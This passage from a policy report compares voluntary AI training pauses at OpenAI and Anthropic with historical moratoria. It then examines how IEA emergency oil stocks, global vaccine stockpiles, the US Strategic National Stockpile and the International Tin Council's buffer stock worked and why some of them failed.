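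Amodei would probably reply that good practices spread. His November essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators fits this account. But a rival loses little by admitting evaluators, while joining a pause means giving up the chance to gain customers as Anthropic waits. OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the day Anthropic announced its delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI should become, but mentions no matching delay.

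According to tbreak, Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release". That is a little harsh, since OpenAI published figures that made its own restrictions look less effective. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop a large training run, keep serving its customers and start again. The evidence for a coordinated pause would be better if a company with no incident of its own had stopped because another company had one, and had let an outsider confirm the pause.

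### How the cases compare

| Pause | Parties | How easily others could see a breach | Cost of waiting | End agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 7 months | Researchers worldwide, at the request of 11 scientists | Hard before publication | Delayed experiments | A planned meeting and a loose condition |
| H5N1, about a year | 39 researchers at first | Hard before publication | Delayed experiments | 60 days, which the researchers extended |
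| US virus funding, 38 months | One government and the researchers it funded | Easy for grants, harder for what happened in the laboratory | Stalled projects, with exceptions for ten | A new review policy, with no date |
| Nuclear tests, almost 3 years | Three governments | Easy in the atmosphere, hard for small underground tests | Slower weapons development | One year at first, then nothing firm |
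| OpenAI, July to August: 2 weeks, longer for some runs | One company | Hard | Delayed research and release | The company's own judgement |
| OpenAI, September: 11 days | One company | Hard | Interrupted research and internal use | The company's own judgement |
| Anthropic, summer: several weeks for riskier training | One company | Hard | Delayed tests and training | The company's own judgement |
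| Anthropic, pre-training: at least 6 weeks | One company | Hard | A later model | January, if the company is satisfied |

Surprisingly, the pause that broke down was the one whose breaches were easiest to see. The Soviet Union announced that it was leaving the moratorium and then tested openly, rather than cheating. Monitoring can reassure a party that its rival is complying, but it can't make the rival want to continue. The biologists' pause held with almost no monitoring, perhaps because they had less to gain from going first. This reading is only plausible, because there are few cases and the pauses differed in many other ways.

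All three research pauses lasted until someone had written rules for doing the work more safely. The AI companies did much the same on a small scale when they repaired their security and then resumed. This pattern would be harder to follow in a pause meant to last until developers can control superintelligent AI, because nobody knows yet what the rules should contain.

Asilomar is the most popular comparison with AI and probably the weakest, because its participants were mostly academics at public institutions. Berg himself wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that a similar meeting would be harder to repeat in fields where many scientists work for companies. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* likewise argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Commercial interests don't necessarily prevent restraint. Anthropic's shares rose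 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay, although investors may have been reacting to something else. But their reaction to a six-week delay is weak evidence of how they would react to one of several years. The comparison with the US funding pause fails for a related reason. No government pays for most frontier training, so none could stop it by withholding grants.

The nuclear moratorium is closer, since it involved hostile governments that each feared falling behind. It is still a poor guide to verification, because a bomb test spreads evidence around the world, while a training run takes place inside a building whose chips could just as well be serving customers. The superpowers also had the reassurance of keeping their existing weapons, as with the missile treaties that Amodei cites, and AI rivals might lack that reassurance. The moratorium is a better guide to how developers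 might prepare for a pause. The Americans rushed to test before it began, and the Soviets prepared new tests during it. AI developers could similarly start large training runs before a deadline and collect chips, data and algorithms during the pause.

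## Emergency oil stocks

A reserve costs money every year, including the many years in which nobody needs it, whereas a pause burdens its parties only while it lasts. Industrial countries pay for oil reserves through the International Energy Agency (IEA), which 16 governments founded in November 1974. Arab producers had imposed an embargo the year before, and importers had scrambled to make separate deals with them. According to the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that scramble helped to triple the price of oil. The IEA's founders wanted rules that would make them share oil instead of competing for it.

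### What members have to hold

The founding treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, at first required each member to hold enough oil to maintain its consumption for 60 days without net imports, which are imports minus exports. In 1976 the governing board, on which every member sits, decided to raise this to 90 days. A country with net imports of 2 million barrels a day must therefore hold

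2 million × 90 = 180 million barrels

Countries that export more oil than they import have no such duty. The United States is now one of them, but it still keeps the world's largest known stockpile, according to KIOS's *Countries agree to a historic release of stockpiled oil* (2026).

The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes three ways to hold emergency oil. A government can buy and keep it, as the United States does with its Strategic Petroleum Reserve. A separate agency can hold it, as in Germany. Or a government can require importers, refiners and wholesalers to keep a minimum amount, which they may use only when the government allows it, as in Britain. Many members combine these methods. A country can also store oil abroad if the host government promises not to block its return. Some members buy "tickets", which are earmarked rather than physical stocks and give the right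 to buy another holder's oil in an emergency.

Ninety days of stocks can amount to less than 90 days of usable oil, because the treaty counts oil in refinery tanks and the working stocks that companies need for daily operations. Since nobody could extract all of this oil even in a severe emergency, each country subtracts 10 per cent from its total. The country in the example therefore needs 200 million barrels to be credited with 180 million. Even after this deduction, much of the oil may be hard to spare if a country relies on its companies' ordinary stocks.

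### The 7 per cent trigger

The treaty set an automatic trigger, one of the types discussed earlier. If the members' combined oil supply fell by 7 per cent, or was about to, each would have to cut its consumption by 7 per cent and share the available oil. At a 12 per cent loss, the required cut rose to 10 per cent. A member's fair share, which the treaty calls its supply right, is

supply right = permitted consumption − required use of its own stocks

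Suppose that the members normally use 40 million barrels a day and lose 10 per cent of their supply, which leaves 36 million. After the compulsory cut they may use 37.2 million, so stocks must provide 1.2 million. A country that normally uses 4 million barrels a day may use 3.72 million. If it has 15 per cent of the group's required stocks, it must draw 0.18 million from them, which leaves a supply right of 3.54 million. If its own production and imports bring in only 3 million, the others owe it 0.54 million a day. If they bring in 3.9 million, it must give up 0.36 million.

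The formula assumes that every country has built up its stocks and reduced its consumption as promised. A country that falls short on either promise gets no extra oil to make up for it, a way to discourage free riders without fining them. The formula works only if countries with oil to spare hand it over, and GAO noted that the treaty provided no sanctions against a member that refused.

A second trigger covered individual countries. A member that lost more than 7 per cent of its normal consumption had to absorb the first 7 per cent itself, and the others would supply the rest.

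The agency's staff, rather than its member governments, decided whether a trigger had been reached. Sharing would then begin within 24 days unless governments voted to stop it. Under the treaty's current voting table of 30 countries, stopping sharing across the group would take at least 23 countries with 60 per cent of the weighted votes, and stopping help for a single country would take 27 countries. According to the IEA's official history, the founders chose this arrangement because an earlier body had needed unanimity in 1973, so a single opponent could block any response.

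### Sweden's shortage in 1979

Iranian oil production stopped during the revolution in December 1978. Sweden suffered a particularly large shortage and tried to invoke the sharing system's trigger for individual countries, but the agency never activated the system. According to an Alicia Patterson Foundation article based on internal memoranda, the oil companies declined to send Sweden enough oil until its government substantially relaxed price controls. An Exxon official said that Sweden was asking the companies to sell expensive oil at a loss, and that refusing was the only way to pressure the government.

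A British minister later told Parliament that two members had temporary shortfalls above 7 per cent between 1978 and 1980 and that both managed without the sharing system (Hansard, 1982). He did not name them, but Sweden was probably one.

The case exposed a gap in the trigger, which depended only on how much oil a country had lost, whatever the cause. If sharing had begun, other members would have had to cut back partly because of Sweden's price controls. In June 1980 the agency's director, Ulf Lantzke, wrote to the members to narrow the trigger. It would apply to embargoes, wars and natural disasters, but not to strikes, normal market fluctuations or a loss that would soon end. This made the trigger less automatic, since somebody now had to judge the cause of a loss.

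The size of the loss was also hard to establish. GAO found the 1979 data so unreliable that nobody could have said with confidence whether a 7 per cent shortage existed. The calculation depended on forecasts of what the companies would have supplied and estimates of how much oil the world had lost.

The worst damage came from a shortage too small to meet the trigger, which took no account of price. The price of oil rose from about $12 or $13 a barrel in December 1978 to between $30 and $37 two years later, as companies and governments rushed to secure supplies. Hansard (1979) records that the governing board instead agreed in March 1979 to a voluntary programme to cut demand by about 5 per cent. GAO reported that most members managed only 2.6 per cent by the end of the year. The State Department thought this assessment too harsh, because savings had reached about 3.5 per cent of consumption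 in the last quarter.

### From sharing to coordinated releases

In 1984 the members agreed that they could consult early and release stocks together without waiting for a 7 per cent loss. Under the older sharing system, officials would have worked out which country owed oil to which, and companies would have redirected tankers. In a coordinated release, members instead sell their oil to whoever will pay the market price, and buyers everywhere benefit if that price falls.

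The agency's staff now first estimate the lost supply, companies' oil stocks and the extra oil producers could pump. Consultations should take a couple of days. According to a description of the procedure that the blogger Kearney reposted, the director can start a release if members agree or don't object within a set period, and members begin to act within 15 days. Each country contributes in proportion to its share of the members' oil consumption.

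A country's contribution depends on how much oil it consumes, but its duty to hold stocks depends on how much it imports, so it can owe oil without having had to store any. In 2026 Canada met its share by promising to produce an additional 23.6 million barrels.

Discretion can also delay a release. Two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the agency still saw no shortage that justified releasing oil. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* (1990) called this "dawdling", but also criticised the 7 per cent trigger as arbitrary and too loosely measured. Members released oil in January 1991.

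Both methods depend on oil companies, which worried about breaking antitrust law. AI developers have the same worry about a pause. American oil companies refused to take part without legal protection. Congress gave them a defence in a 1975 law, on condition that they kept records and let government monitors attend meetings. The European Commission later granted an exemption. The American protection needed renewal every few years and briefly lapsed at least once. It came close to expiring during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991.

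### Every collective release

Members have released stocks together six times, most recently in 2026. There was no collective release in 2025.

| Decision | Cause | Amount | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, including fuel savings | More than five months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, as the air war began |
| September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina, followed by Rita | 60 million barrels | Four days after Katrina hit Louisiana |
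| June 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels | About four months after the fighting began |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels | Five days after the invasion |
| April 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 120 million barrels | Five weeks after the invasion, for delivery over six months |
| March 2026 | War with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz | 400 million barrels | 11 days after the war began; about 330 million delivered by mid-October |

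Members offered or promised these amounts, but buyers did not always want them. Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026) puts American sales at about 17 million barrels in 1991 and 11 million in 2005.

The 2026 release was by far the largest, but so was the loss of supply. Before the war, tankers carried about 20 million barrels of oil and oil products a day through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. The whole release would have replaced that flow for 20 days. But Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reported that members had released about 330 million barrels by 15 October, 218 days after the decision. This was an average of 1.5 million barrels a day, less than 8 per cent of the pre-war flow.

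The United States had planned to deliver its 172 million barrels over about 120 days, according to Offshore Technology, but was still awarding contracts for the last 40 million in the autumn. Although the members agreed within two weeks of the first attack, they then needed more than seven months to deliver the oil.

Much of the oil was also the wrong kind. Members pledged 426 million barrels, of which 301 million were crude oil and 125 million were refined products (IEA, 2026). The war had damaged refineries as well as stopping tankers, so drivers and airlines were short of diesel and jet fuel. In October the members agreed to speed up the remaining deliveries, which included more than 20 million barrels of diesel, according to *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On* (Schuler, 2026). Refined fuel costs more to store, which helps explain why countries with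 large refining industries mostly hold crude.

In April, BOE Report (2026) quoted Fatih Birol, the agency's director, as saying that the release was "not a solution" to the loss of production and the closure of the strait.

### How much a release lowers prices

The effect of a release on prices is hard to measure because governments release oil when other news is also moving the market. On 17 January 1991, the day the Gulf War release began, American crude fell by about a third, but traders had also just learned that the first air attacks had gone well and that Saudi oil fields were safe. When the agency announced the Libya release on 23 June 2011, Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell by about 6 per cent, but it was above its earlier level within about two weeks.

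Prices in 2026 were equally hard to interpret. Oil cost about $70 a barrel before the war and nearly $120 at its peak on 8 March. It dropped below $87 two days later, after a newspaper reported that a release was coming, but Brent was above $100 again by 16 March. On 25 March Birol told reporters that prices had fallen by $18 a barrel, S&P Global reported. Little of the emergency oil had reached the market by then. Traders may well have lowered prices because they expected it, but some of the fall could have had other causes.

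Economists can estimate the effect indirectly, from how strongly oil producers and consumers respond to price. The approximate rule is

fall in price (%) ≈ extra supply (%) / (demand response + supply response)

where each response is the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1 per cent. Caldara, Cavallo and Iacoviello, in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2019, used a statistical model of the world oil market to estimate short-run responses of about 0.14 for demand and 0.10 for supply. Releasing 400 million barrels over 120 days would add 3.3 million a day, or 3.3 per cent of the 101 million that the world used before the war. The price would then be about

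3.3 / 0.24 ≈ 14%

lower than without the release. At the actual average of 1.5 million barrels a day, it would be about 6 per cent lower. The responses come from mostly calmer periods, so they may be a poor guide to a shortage this large, but the calculation does show that slow delivery can cost a release more than half its effect.

The US Treasury used a similar method to estimate that the 2022 releases had lowered the American petrol price by 17 to 42 cents a gallon, or about $7 to $18 a barrel. The range is wide because published estimates of the responses vary. The Treasury was judging its own government's policy, which is a reason to give more weight to the lower half of the range.

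### Whether public stocks displace private ones

Economists have long objected that a public reserve adds less oil than it appears to. Companies store oil partly to sell when prices jump. If they expect the government to sell then too and keep prices down, storing oil is less profitable, so they store less. If companies cut their own stocks by 30 million barrels for every 100 million in the public reserve, the reserve adds only 70 million to the total. Companies can also weaken a release by storing some of the oil. If they store one barrel in four, a release that would have lowered the price by 14 per cent lowers it by only about 10.

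Brian Wright and Jeffrey Williams modelled the first effect in the *Bell Journal of Economics* in 1982. In their analysis, public stocks displace private ones. But companies also store too little if they expect the government to impose price controls in a crisis, because they would pay for storage and lose the profit. This shortfall is a good argument for a public reserve, and Sweden's experience suggests that the expectation of price controls was realistic.

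Government releases in 2026 may have displaced some oil that private companies and other countries would otherwise have drawn from their own stocks. The data company Kpler estimated that emergency and commercial stocks around the world fell by a combined 370 million barrels or so between March and early December. IEA members alone had released about 330 million by mid-October, so private companies and other countries seem to have used little of their own oil, on balance. The evidence is weak because Kpler relies partly on satellite images and doesn't count exactly the same oil as the IEA.

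Compulsory industry stocks partly avoid the problem, because companies can't legally reduce them when the government builds its own. But a company may count oil it would have stored anyway towards its legal minimum, in which case the rule adds little to total stocks.

### Neglect, politics and old caverns

The members as a group have kept well above the 90-day minimum. An IEA review put their stocks at 108 days of net imports in 2000, an all-time low, and 122 days in 2007. But individual members have fallen short. Australia, for example, dropped below 90 days in 2012 and stayed there for more than a decade. The agency can criticise such a country in its regular reviews but can't fine it, and the country still benefits when the others release oil.

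Releasing oil is also politically tempting. The IEA describes its system as a response to lost supply rather than a way to manage prices, but voters notice the price of petrol. In September 2000, about six weeks before a presidential election, President Clinton released 30 million barrels from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. He cited a possible shortage of heating oil, and his opponents accused him of trying to help his vice-president win. Congress has also ordered sales just to raise money. In Scripps News' *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982*, energy consultant Bob McNally blames both parties for this. He also thinks the Biden administration released too much in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted supply less than the market had feared.

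Refilling a reserve takes much longer than emptying it. The United States started filling its reserve in 1977 and took more than 30 years to finish. The stock fell to about 347 million barrels in mid-2023, after the Ukraine releases. It had recovered only to about 415 million when the Iran war began, well below its capacity of 715 million. By early December 2026 it was down to 270 million, and analysts expected it to reach about 240 million. At the pace of the last refill, roughly 2 million barrels a month, refilling it from 240 million barrels would take about 19 years. At the pre-war price of $70 a barrel, the oil would cost about $33 billion.

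The American reserve faces physical limits as well as financial ones. Its oil sits in caverns that engineers hollowed out of underground salt along the Gulf Coast. Operators remove the oil by pumping in water, which dissolves some of the salt and enlarges the cavern, so each cavern can survive only a limited number of complete withdrawals. KIOS reports that damage to the caverns had already slowed refilling before the war. Analysts now disagree about how much more oil the government can remove without harming the caverns, and many suspect that the reserve is at or near its working minimum. Andy Lipow, an oil consultant, expects any further withdrawals to be much slower.

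Other members still had oil. In October, *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the members' remaining emergency stocks at roughly 1.1 billion barrels. But the United States had promised 40 per cent of the 2026 release, and the other members would find it hard to replace that share if another crisis came soon.

The agency's founders included most of the largest oil importers of 1974, but its members now consume less than half of the world's oil. China and India are associates, with no duty to hold stocks or join a release, although both benefit when a release lowers the world price. They could also cancel much of that effect by buying the cheaper oil to fill their own tanks. During a major disruption, the agency therefore asks its associates whether they would sell some of their own oil or at least hold off on stockpiling, though they are free to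 refuse.

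## Vaccine and medical stockpiles

The IEA's associates benefit from an oil release without having to store any oil. Similarly, any government with a serious outbreak can apply for doses from the global emergency vaccine stockpiles, even if it has never paid for any. Donors still have a reason to contribute, because stopping an outbreak early in one country makes it less likely to spread to others.

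### Emergency vaccines for any country

The International Coordinating Group on Vaccine Provision (ICG) decides who gets the vaccines. It began work in January 1997, after major meningitis outbreaks in Africa. Its four members are the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN children's agency UNICEF, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. WHO gives these figures for the four stockpiles:

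| Vaccine | Since | Intended stock | Sent out by October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 1997 | 4 million doses (for 2023) | Almost 64 million doses |
| Yellow fever | 2001 | 6 million doses | About 99 million doses |
| Cholera | 2013 | 5 million doses | Almost 73 million doses |
| Ebola | 2021 | 500,000 doses | 7,370 doses |

The vaccines stay in the manufacturers' warehouses until the ICG releases them. UNICEF chooses the suppliers, orders replacements and ships the doses. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, pays for the stocks. According to Gavi's *Everything you need to know about global emergency vaccine stockpiles*, richer countries can get doses just as quickly but must reimburse the cost.

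An applicant must show evidence of an outbreak, including laboratory confirmation. It also needs a vaccination plan, enough cold storage and the capacity to run a campaign. The ICG considers how much vaccine the country already has and how much is left in the stockpile.

A country should apply within seven days of confirming the outbreak. WHO then has a day to pass the application to the other members, who have two working days to reach a consensus once they have all the information. UNICEF has seven days to deliver, and the country should start vaccinating within another ten. If everyone met these targets, vaccination would begin about four weeks after confirmation.

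In practice it has often taken much longer. Maffioli and Lu (2025), in *Allocation of Oral Cholera Vaccines in Africa*, studied 25 countries between 2013 and 2019. Decisions took 10.4 days on average and delivery took another 84, which together is slightly longer than the average outbreak of about 90 days. These averages overstate the delays in emergencies because they include preventive campaigns, which can wait. Countries were also much more likely to receive vaccine in a month when they had an outbreak. But of the 88.1 million doses that countries requested, international agencies approved 73.6 million and delivered 50.6 million, or 57 per cent of the original requests.

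The criteria can also work against the countries in most trouble. Maffioli and Lu found that countries with weak institutions, and those dealing with conflict and refugees, were less likely to request or receive vaccine. Sending doses only where officials can use them prevents waste, but a government will struggle to produce a convincing vaccination plan during a war. ICG members working in the country can help by applying on its behalf.

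Emergency vaccination still appears to save many lives. Burnet Institute's *Global vaccine stockpiles prevented more than 5.8 million cases* summarises a study of 210 outbreaks of five diseases, including measles, which the ICG does not cover. According to ReliefWeb, the study estimated that emergency vaccination reduced deaths by 99 per cent in yellow fever outbreaks and 76 per cent in Ebola outbreaks. Gavi funded the research, and the estimates depend on a judgement about how each outbreak would have gone without vaccine.

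### The cholera shortage

The ICG used to provide two doses of cholera vaccine per person. In October 2022, faced with outbreaks in 29 countries, it switched to one dose, according to Irving's *Cholera Outbreak Strikes 29 Countries, Highlights Vaccine Shortage*. Preventive campaigns stopped the same year.

One dose protects people for about six months, while two protect them for up to five years. Manufacturers supplied about 35 million doses in 2022, which would buy at most

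two doses each: 17.5 million people × 5 years = 87.5 million years of protection

one dose each: 35 million people × 0.5 years = 17.5 million years of protection

The ICG therefore reached twice as many people by giving up as much as four fifths of the total protection. This was probably the right choice during an emergency, since most outbreaks end within months, but it left the same people vulnerable to the next outbreak.

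A better release rule couldn't have avoided that choice. A supply of 35 million doses a year is about 2.9 million a month. If the ICG had approved requests for 4 million a month, a full emergency stock of 5 million would have lasted

5 / (4 − 2.9) ≈ 4.5 months

After that, countries would have received 2.9 million doses a month in total, however quickly or fairly the ICG decided. Only more production reduces the number who go without, because a release rule just determines who they are.

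Production was low because few companies want to make the vaccine. UNICEF's *Global emergency vaccine stockpiles* explains that demand for such vaccines comes in bursts and profits are small, so manufacturers have little reason to invest, and adding capacity can take years. Sanofi's Indian subsidiary, one of only two suppliers, was leaving the market when the ICG cut the dose. The stockpile ran out in October 2024. By then a South Korean company, EuBiologics, was the only producer. Health Policy Watch reported that a simplified version of the company's vaccine would raise output from about 45 million doses in 2024 to 90 million by 2026.

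Supply recovered, though more slowly than that. In mid-2025 Gavi told its board that the stockpile had been full since November 2024, despite record demand. Manufacturers supplied nearly 70 million doses in 2025. Preventive campaigns resumed in February 2026 after a break of more than three years, with a first allocation of 20 million doses for Mozambique, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Bangladesh, according to allAfrica's *Preventive Cholera Vaccination Resumes As Global Supply Reaches Critical Milestone*. Mediafax's *OMS reia vaccinarea preventivă împotriva holerei după trei ani de pauză* reported that one dose remained the standard for outbreaks. Cholera cases fell in 2025, but deaths rose to almost 7,600.

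On 22 June 2026, UNICEF's *2026 Cholera Emergency Stockpile* (2026) listed exactly 5 million vaccine doses, the minimum that WHO wants available at all times. That is about 26 days of production at the 2025 rate. The stockpile is a small buffer between one factory and the countries waiting for its output. It refills within weeks when production exceeds demand, whereas the American oil reserve takes years. However, the cholera stockpile can't cover a long shortage or a serious problem at the factory.

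### The American stockpile in 2020

The United States created its Strategic National Stockpile in 1998 to prepare for chemical and biological attacks. Congress and successive administrations later expanded it to cover pandemics and natural disasters. The stockpile is meant to supplement the medicines and equipment that states and cities hold.

When COVID-19 arrived, the US national stockpile contained about 12 or 13 million N95 respirators, which filter out most airborne particles, and 30 million surgical masks. *At the Epicenter of COVID-19* puts this at about 1 per cent of what the country needed. During the 2009 flu pandemic, officials had distributed 85 million N95s bought with emergency funding, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. Manufacturers called for immediate restocking that year, but the government never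 replaced most of the respirators.

The stockpile's managers had about $600 million a year and gave priority to drugs and equipment that they could not quickly buy elsewhere (*Number of the Day*, The Fiscal Times, 2020). The Government Accountability Office found that the government committed nearly $5 billion of the stockpile's ordinary funding between 2015 and 2021, mostly to anthrax and smallpox. This was a reasonable policy for an attack on one city, because smallpox vaccine is not sold in shops and masks were cheap and plentiful. But in a pandemic, hospitals everywhere want masks at once, so goods that are normally easy to buy may be among the hardest to get.

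New masks alone would not have solved the problem. *Development, manufacturing, and preliminary validation of a reusable half-face respirator* describes a 2015 model in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that a severe pandemic would require between 1.7 and 7.3 billion respirators. The 85 million from 2009 would have met 5 per cent of the lower figure. They could have protected health workers for the first few weeks, but the country also needed factories that could increase production during that time.

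The stockpile's staff quickly delivered what they had, shipping 90 per cent of the relevant supplies in three rounds between 11 and 24 March 2020, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023). Their plan, adapted from one for influenza, allocated supplies by population. This approach is fast and hard to dispute, but a state with few patients gets as much per resident as a state whose hospitals are full. The ICG's method considers the severity of each outbreak, so it sends doses where they are more useful, but it requires applications and evidence.

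States, hospitals and the federal government then competed for whatever was on the market. Most hospitals had kept only enough supplies for immediate use, because storage costs money, and states had no stockpiles. Some hospitals bought protective equipment from paint shops and beauty salons. The health department (HHS) placed its first bulk order for N95s on 12 March, and Fortune (2020) reported that large deliveries would not arrive until the end of April. The auditors concluded that staff had distributed the limited stock effectively, and that the shortage came from earlier decisions and from supply chains they didn't control.

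### Expiry, irregular funding and unclear authority

Apart from a lack of production, medical stockpiles fail mostly because goods expire, funding is irregular, nobody is sure who is in charge, or suppliers break promises when their own countries need the goods.

*The necessity of healthcare supply chain resilience for crisis preparedness* reports that Canadian authorities stockpiled masks after the 2003 SARS outbreak but did not pass enough of them on to hospitals before they expired. The usual remedy is rotation, in which hospitals use the oldest items and the reserve buys new ones. The cholera vaccine stockpile rotates automatically because demand is constant. Ebola vaccine is harder to rotate because outbreaks are rare and may need only a few thousand of the 500,000 doses in reserve.

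Each addition to a reserve is also a permanent expense, because the items expire and have to be replaced. In the United States, another agency pays for many new drugs, but the stockpile has to store and replace them. The stockpile's 2019 budget request would have covered replacing expiring items but not filling all known gaps.

Governments tend to fund preparedness after a disaster and then lose interest. While the CDC ran the American stockpile, officials said they could not ask for more money without taking it from the agency's other programmes. After COVID-19, HHS put $17 billion into more than 80 contracts to make medical supplies in the United States, but its authority to fund construction came from emergency laws and was due to end with the emergency money. When auditors listed insufficient funding among the stockpile's internal problems, HHS objected that Congress sets the budget.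 Both had a point, and this kind of disagreement can leave no one responsible for a shortage. Funding for international stocks is no more secure. In July 2025, Gavi was almost $3 billion short of its five-year budget goal, according to WBHM's *The world keeps millions of vaccines on ice. Is it worth it?*.

Authority over the American stockpile was confused well before the pandemic. HHS moved it from the CDC to another office in October 2018, and auditors found no plan for integrating the two. Staff had to switch between two computer systems. The committee that recommended what to buy did not meet from 2018 to 2020, so managers relied on a 2016 review of the stockpile. On 19 March 2020, between the first and last shipments, the White House put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge instead of HHS, which had told the states how to request supplies two weeks earlier. State officials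 received conflicting instructions, and some deliveries arrived at warehouses when nobody was there to receive them. In 2024 GAO reported that the main guidance for users of the stockpile still dated from 2014 and didn't reflect which agency now ran it.

### Promises of vaccine that nobody has made yet

Nobody can store a perfectly matched vaccine against a flu strain that has not yet appeared, but contracts to supply one can be signed in advance. WHO's members adopted such a system in 2011, after a dispute in which Indonesia had withheld samples of bird flu virus because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* (2024) explains that countries share viruses with an international network of laboratories, and companies that receive material from the network sign binding contracts to supply WHO in a pandemic.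 Manufacturers that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year towards preparedness.

WHO's standard contract, *SMTA 2*, requires a manufacturer of vaccines or antiviral drugs to choose at least two commitments from a list. One option is to donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced. By 2026 the contracts covered about 11 per cent of expected production, according to *15 years of PIP implementation*.

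A percentage has an advantage over a fixed number of doses. If manufacturers made 100 million doses a month, WHO would receive 11 million from the first month, rather than waiting until richer buyers had filled their orders. If production were half as large, WHO and everyone else would get half as much, and no company could claim that it had too few doses to keep its promise.

Still, these contracts are weaker than an earmarked stock, because the goods don't exist when the company makes the promise. A new flu vaccine usually takes about half a year to produce. The framework also covers only influenza, so it did not apply to COVID-19, and no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011 to test it.

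COVID-19 did test other promises. The American pandemic exercise of August 2019 had predicted that countries would keep medical supplies for their own citizens, and in March 2020 they did. Germany banned most exports of masks, and France requisitioned its own supplies. In April the White House pressed the manufacturer 3M to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America, but soon agreed to let the exports continue.

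The same thing happened with vaccines in 2021. COVAX, a scheme that Gavi and WHO helped to run, had contracted for a large share of its early doses with the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India that March, the Indian government held back exports, and COVAX received no more Indian doses until November. It had hoped to deliver about 2 billion doses worldwide in 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion. Rich countries had meanwhile ordered far more than they needed. Canada's contracts, for example, could have covered its population several times over. These countries could hoard doses without breaking any contracts because they had signed theirs first.

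A supply contract with a company does not bind the government of the country where the factory is located, which can still ban exports. Such a contract is most likely to fail in a worldwide emergency, when that country needs the goods too. WHO can reduce the risk by signing contracts with companies in many countries, so that one export ban stops only part of the supply.

For goods that keep, such as masks, planners can combine promises with a physical stock that lasts until deliveries arrive:

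stock needed = monthly use × (normal delivery time + possible delay)

A country that uses 10 million masks a month and has a contract for more to arrive in two months needs 20 million in store. If an export ban could delay that delivery by another eight months, as India's did for COVAX, it needs 100 million. A planner who trusts the contract would buy only a fifth of the masks the country might need.

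Stockpiling goods makes them more secure only if nobody else can stop them from leaving storage. Gavi's *What is the cholera vaccine stockpile?* describes vaccines that are ready to ship but sit in a single warehouse outside Seoul, owned by EuBiologics. South Korea could block their export. It has little reason to, because cholera is rare there, but a stock of masks or coronavirus vaccine in the same building would have been much less secure in 2020 or 2021.

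## Shared reserves of tin, rice, currency and nuclear fuel

The cholera vaccine stockpile ran out in 2024 because countries needed more vaccine than one factory could make, and an international tin reserve ran out of money in 1985. A reserve can also fail while it is full, if its intended users can't use it or don't want to. Asia's shared reserves of rice and currency and an international bank of nuclear fuel in Kazakhstan have released little or nothing, so it is harder to tell whether they have failed.

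### Why the tin reserve ran out of money

From 1956, the International Tin Council ran six successive agreements between countries that produced tin and countries that bought it. It tried to keep prices steady in ordinary times as well as emergencies. *Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory, 1990) explains that the Council set a floor and a ceiling price, and a manager traded a "buffer stock" of tin to keep the market price between them. The first band ran from £640 to £880 a tonne. The manager bought at or below the floor and sold at or above the ceiling. The manager could also buy below £720 and sell above £800, but normally did nothing between those two prices. The Council could order its producing members to export less, which was supposed to be its main tool.

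A buffer stock can sell only the tin it has and buy only what it can pay for. The International Tin Council ran out of money defending its floor price in 1958, but it was not insolvent because it had no bank debts. From 1965 it could borrow against its tin.

In 1981, during a deep recession, the world used only 85 per cent as much tin as it produced. The Council raised its price band anyway. With consumption of roughly 180,000 tonnes a year, the surplus would be

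180,000 / 0.85 − 180,000 ≈ 32,000 tonnes a year

The sixth agreement, in 1982, allowed for a stock of 50,000 tonnes, but the United States and Bolivia had left, and the Council started with resources for only 40,000. A surplus of that size would use them up in 15 months. Producing members cut their exports by almost 40 per cent, but Brazil, which had never joined, exported more than 14,000 tonnes in 1984, and smugglers exported about as much. The share of the world's tin mined by Council members fell from 74 per cent in 1980 to 52 per cent in 1984.

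Exchange rates made the Council's problems worse. It set its price band in Malaysian ringgits, which followed the US dollar, but borrowed mostly in pounds. As the dollar rose, the floor rose from £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985. When the pound then recovered, the tin that the banks held as security lost value. The banks required tin worth 125 per cent of each loan, so a 10 per cent fall in price left the Council £12.5 million short on a loan of £100 million. Canada suggested lowering the floor, but a change needed two thirds of the producers' votes and two thirds of the consumers' votes, and Malaysia alone could block it. On 24 October 1985 the manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to say that the Council had run out of money.

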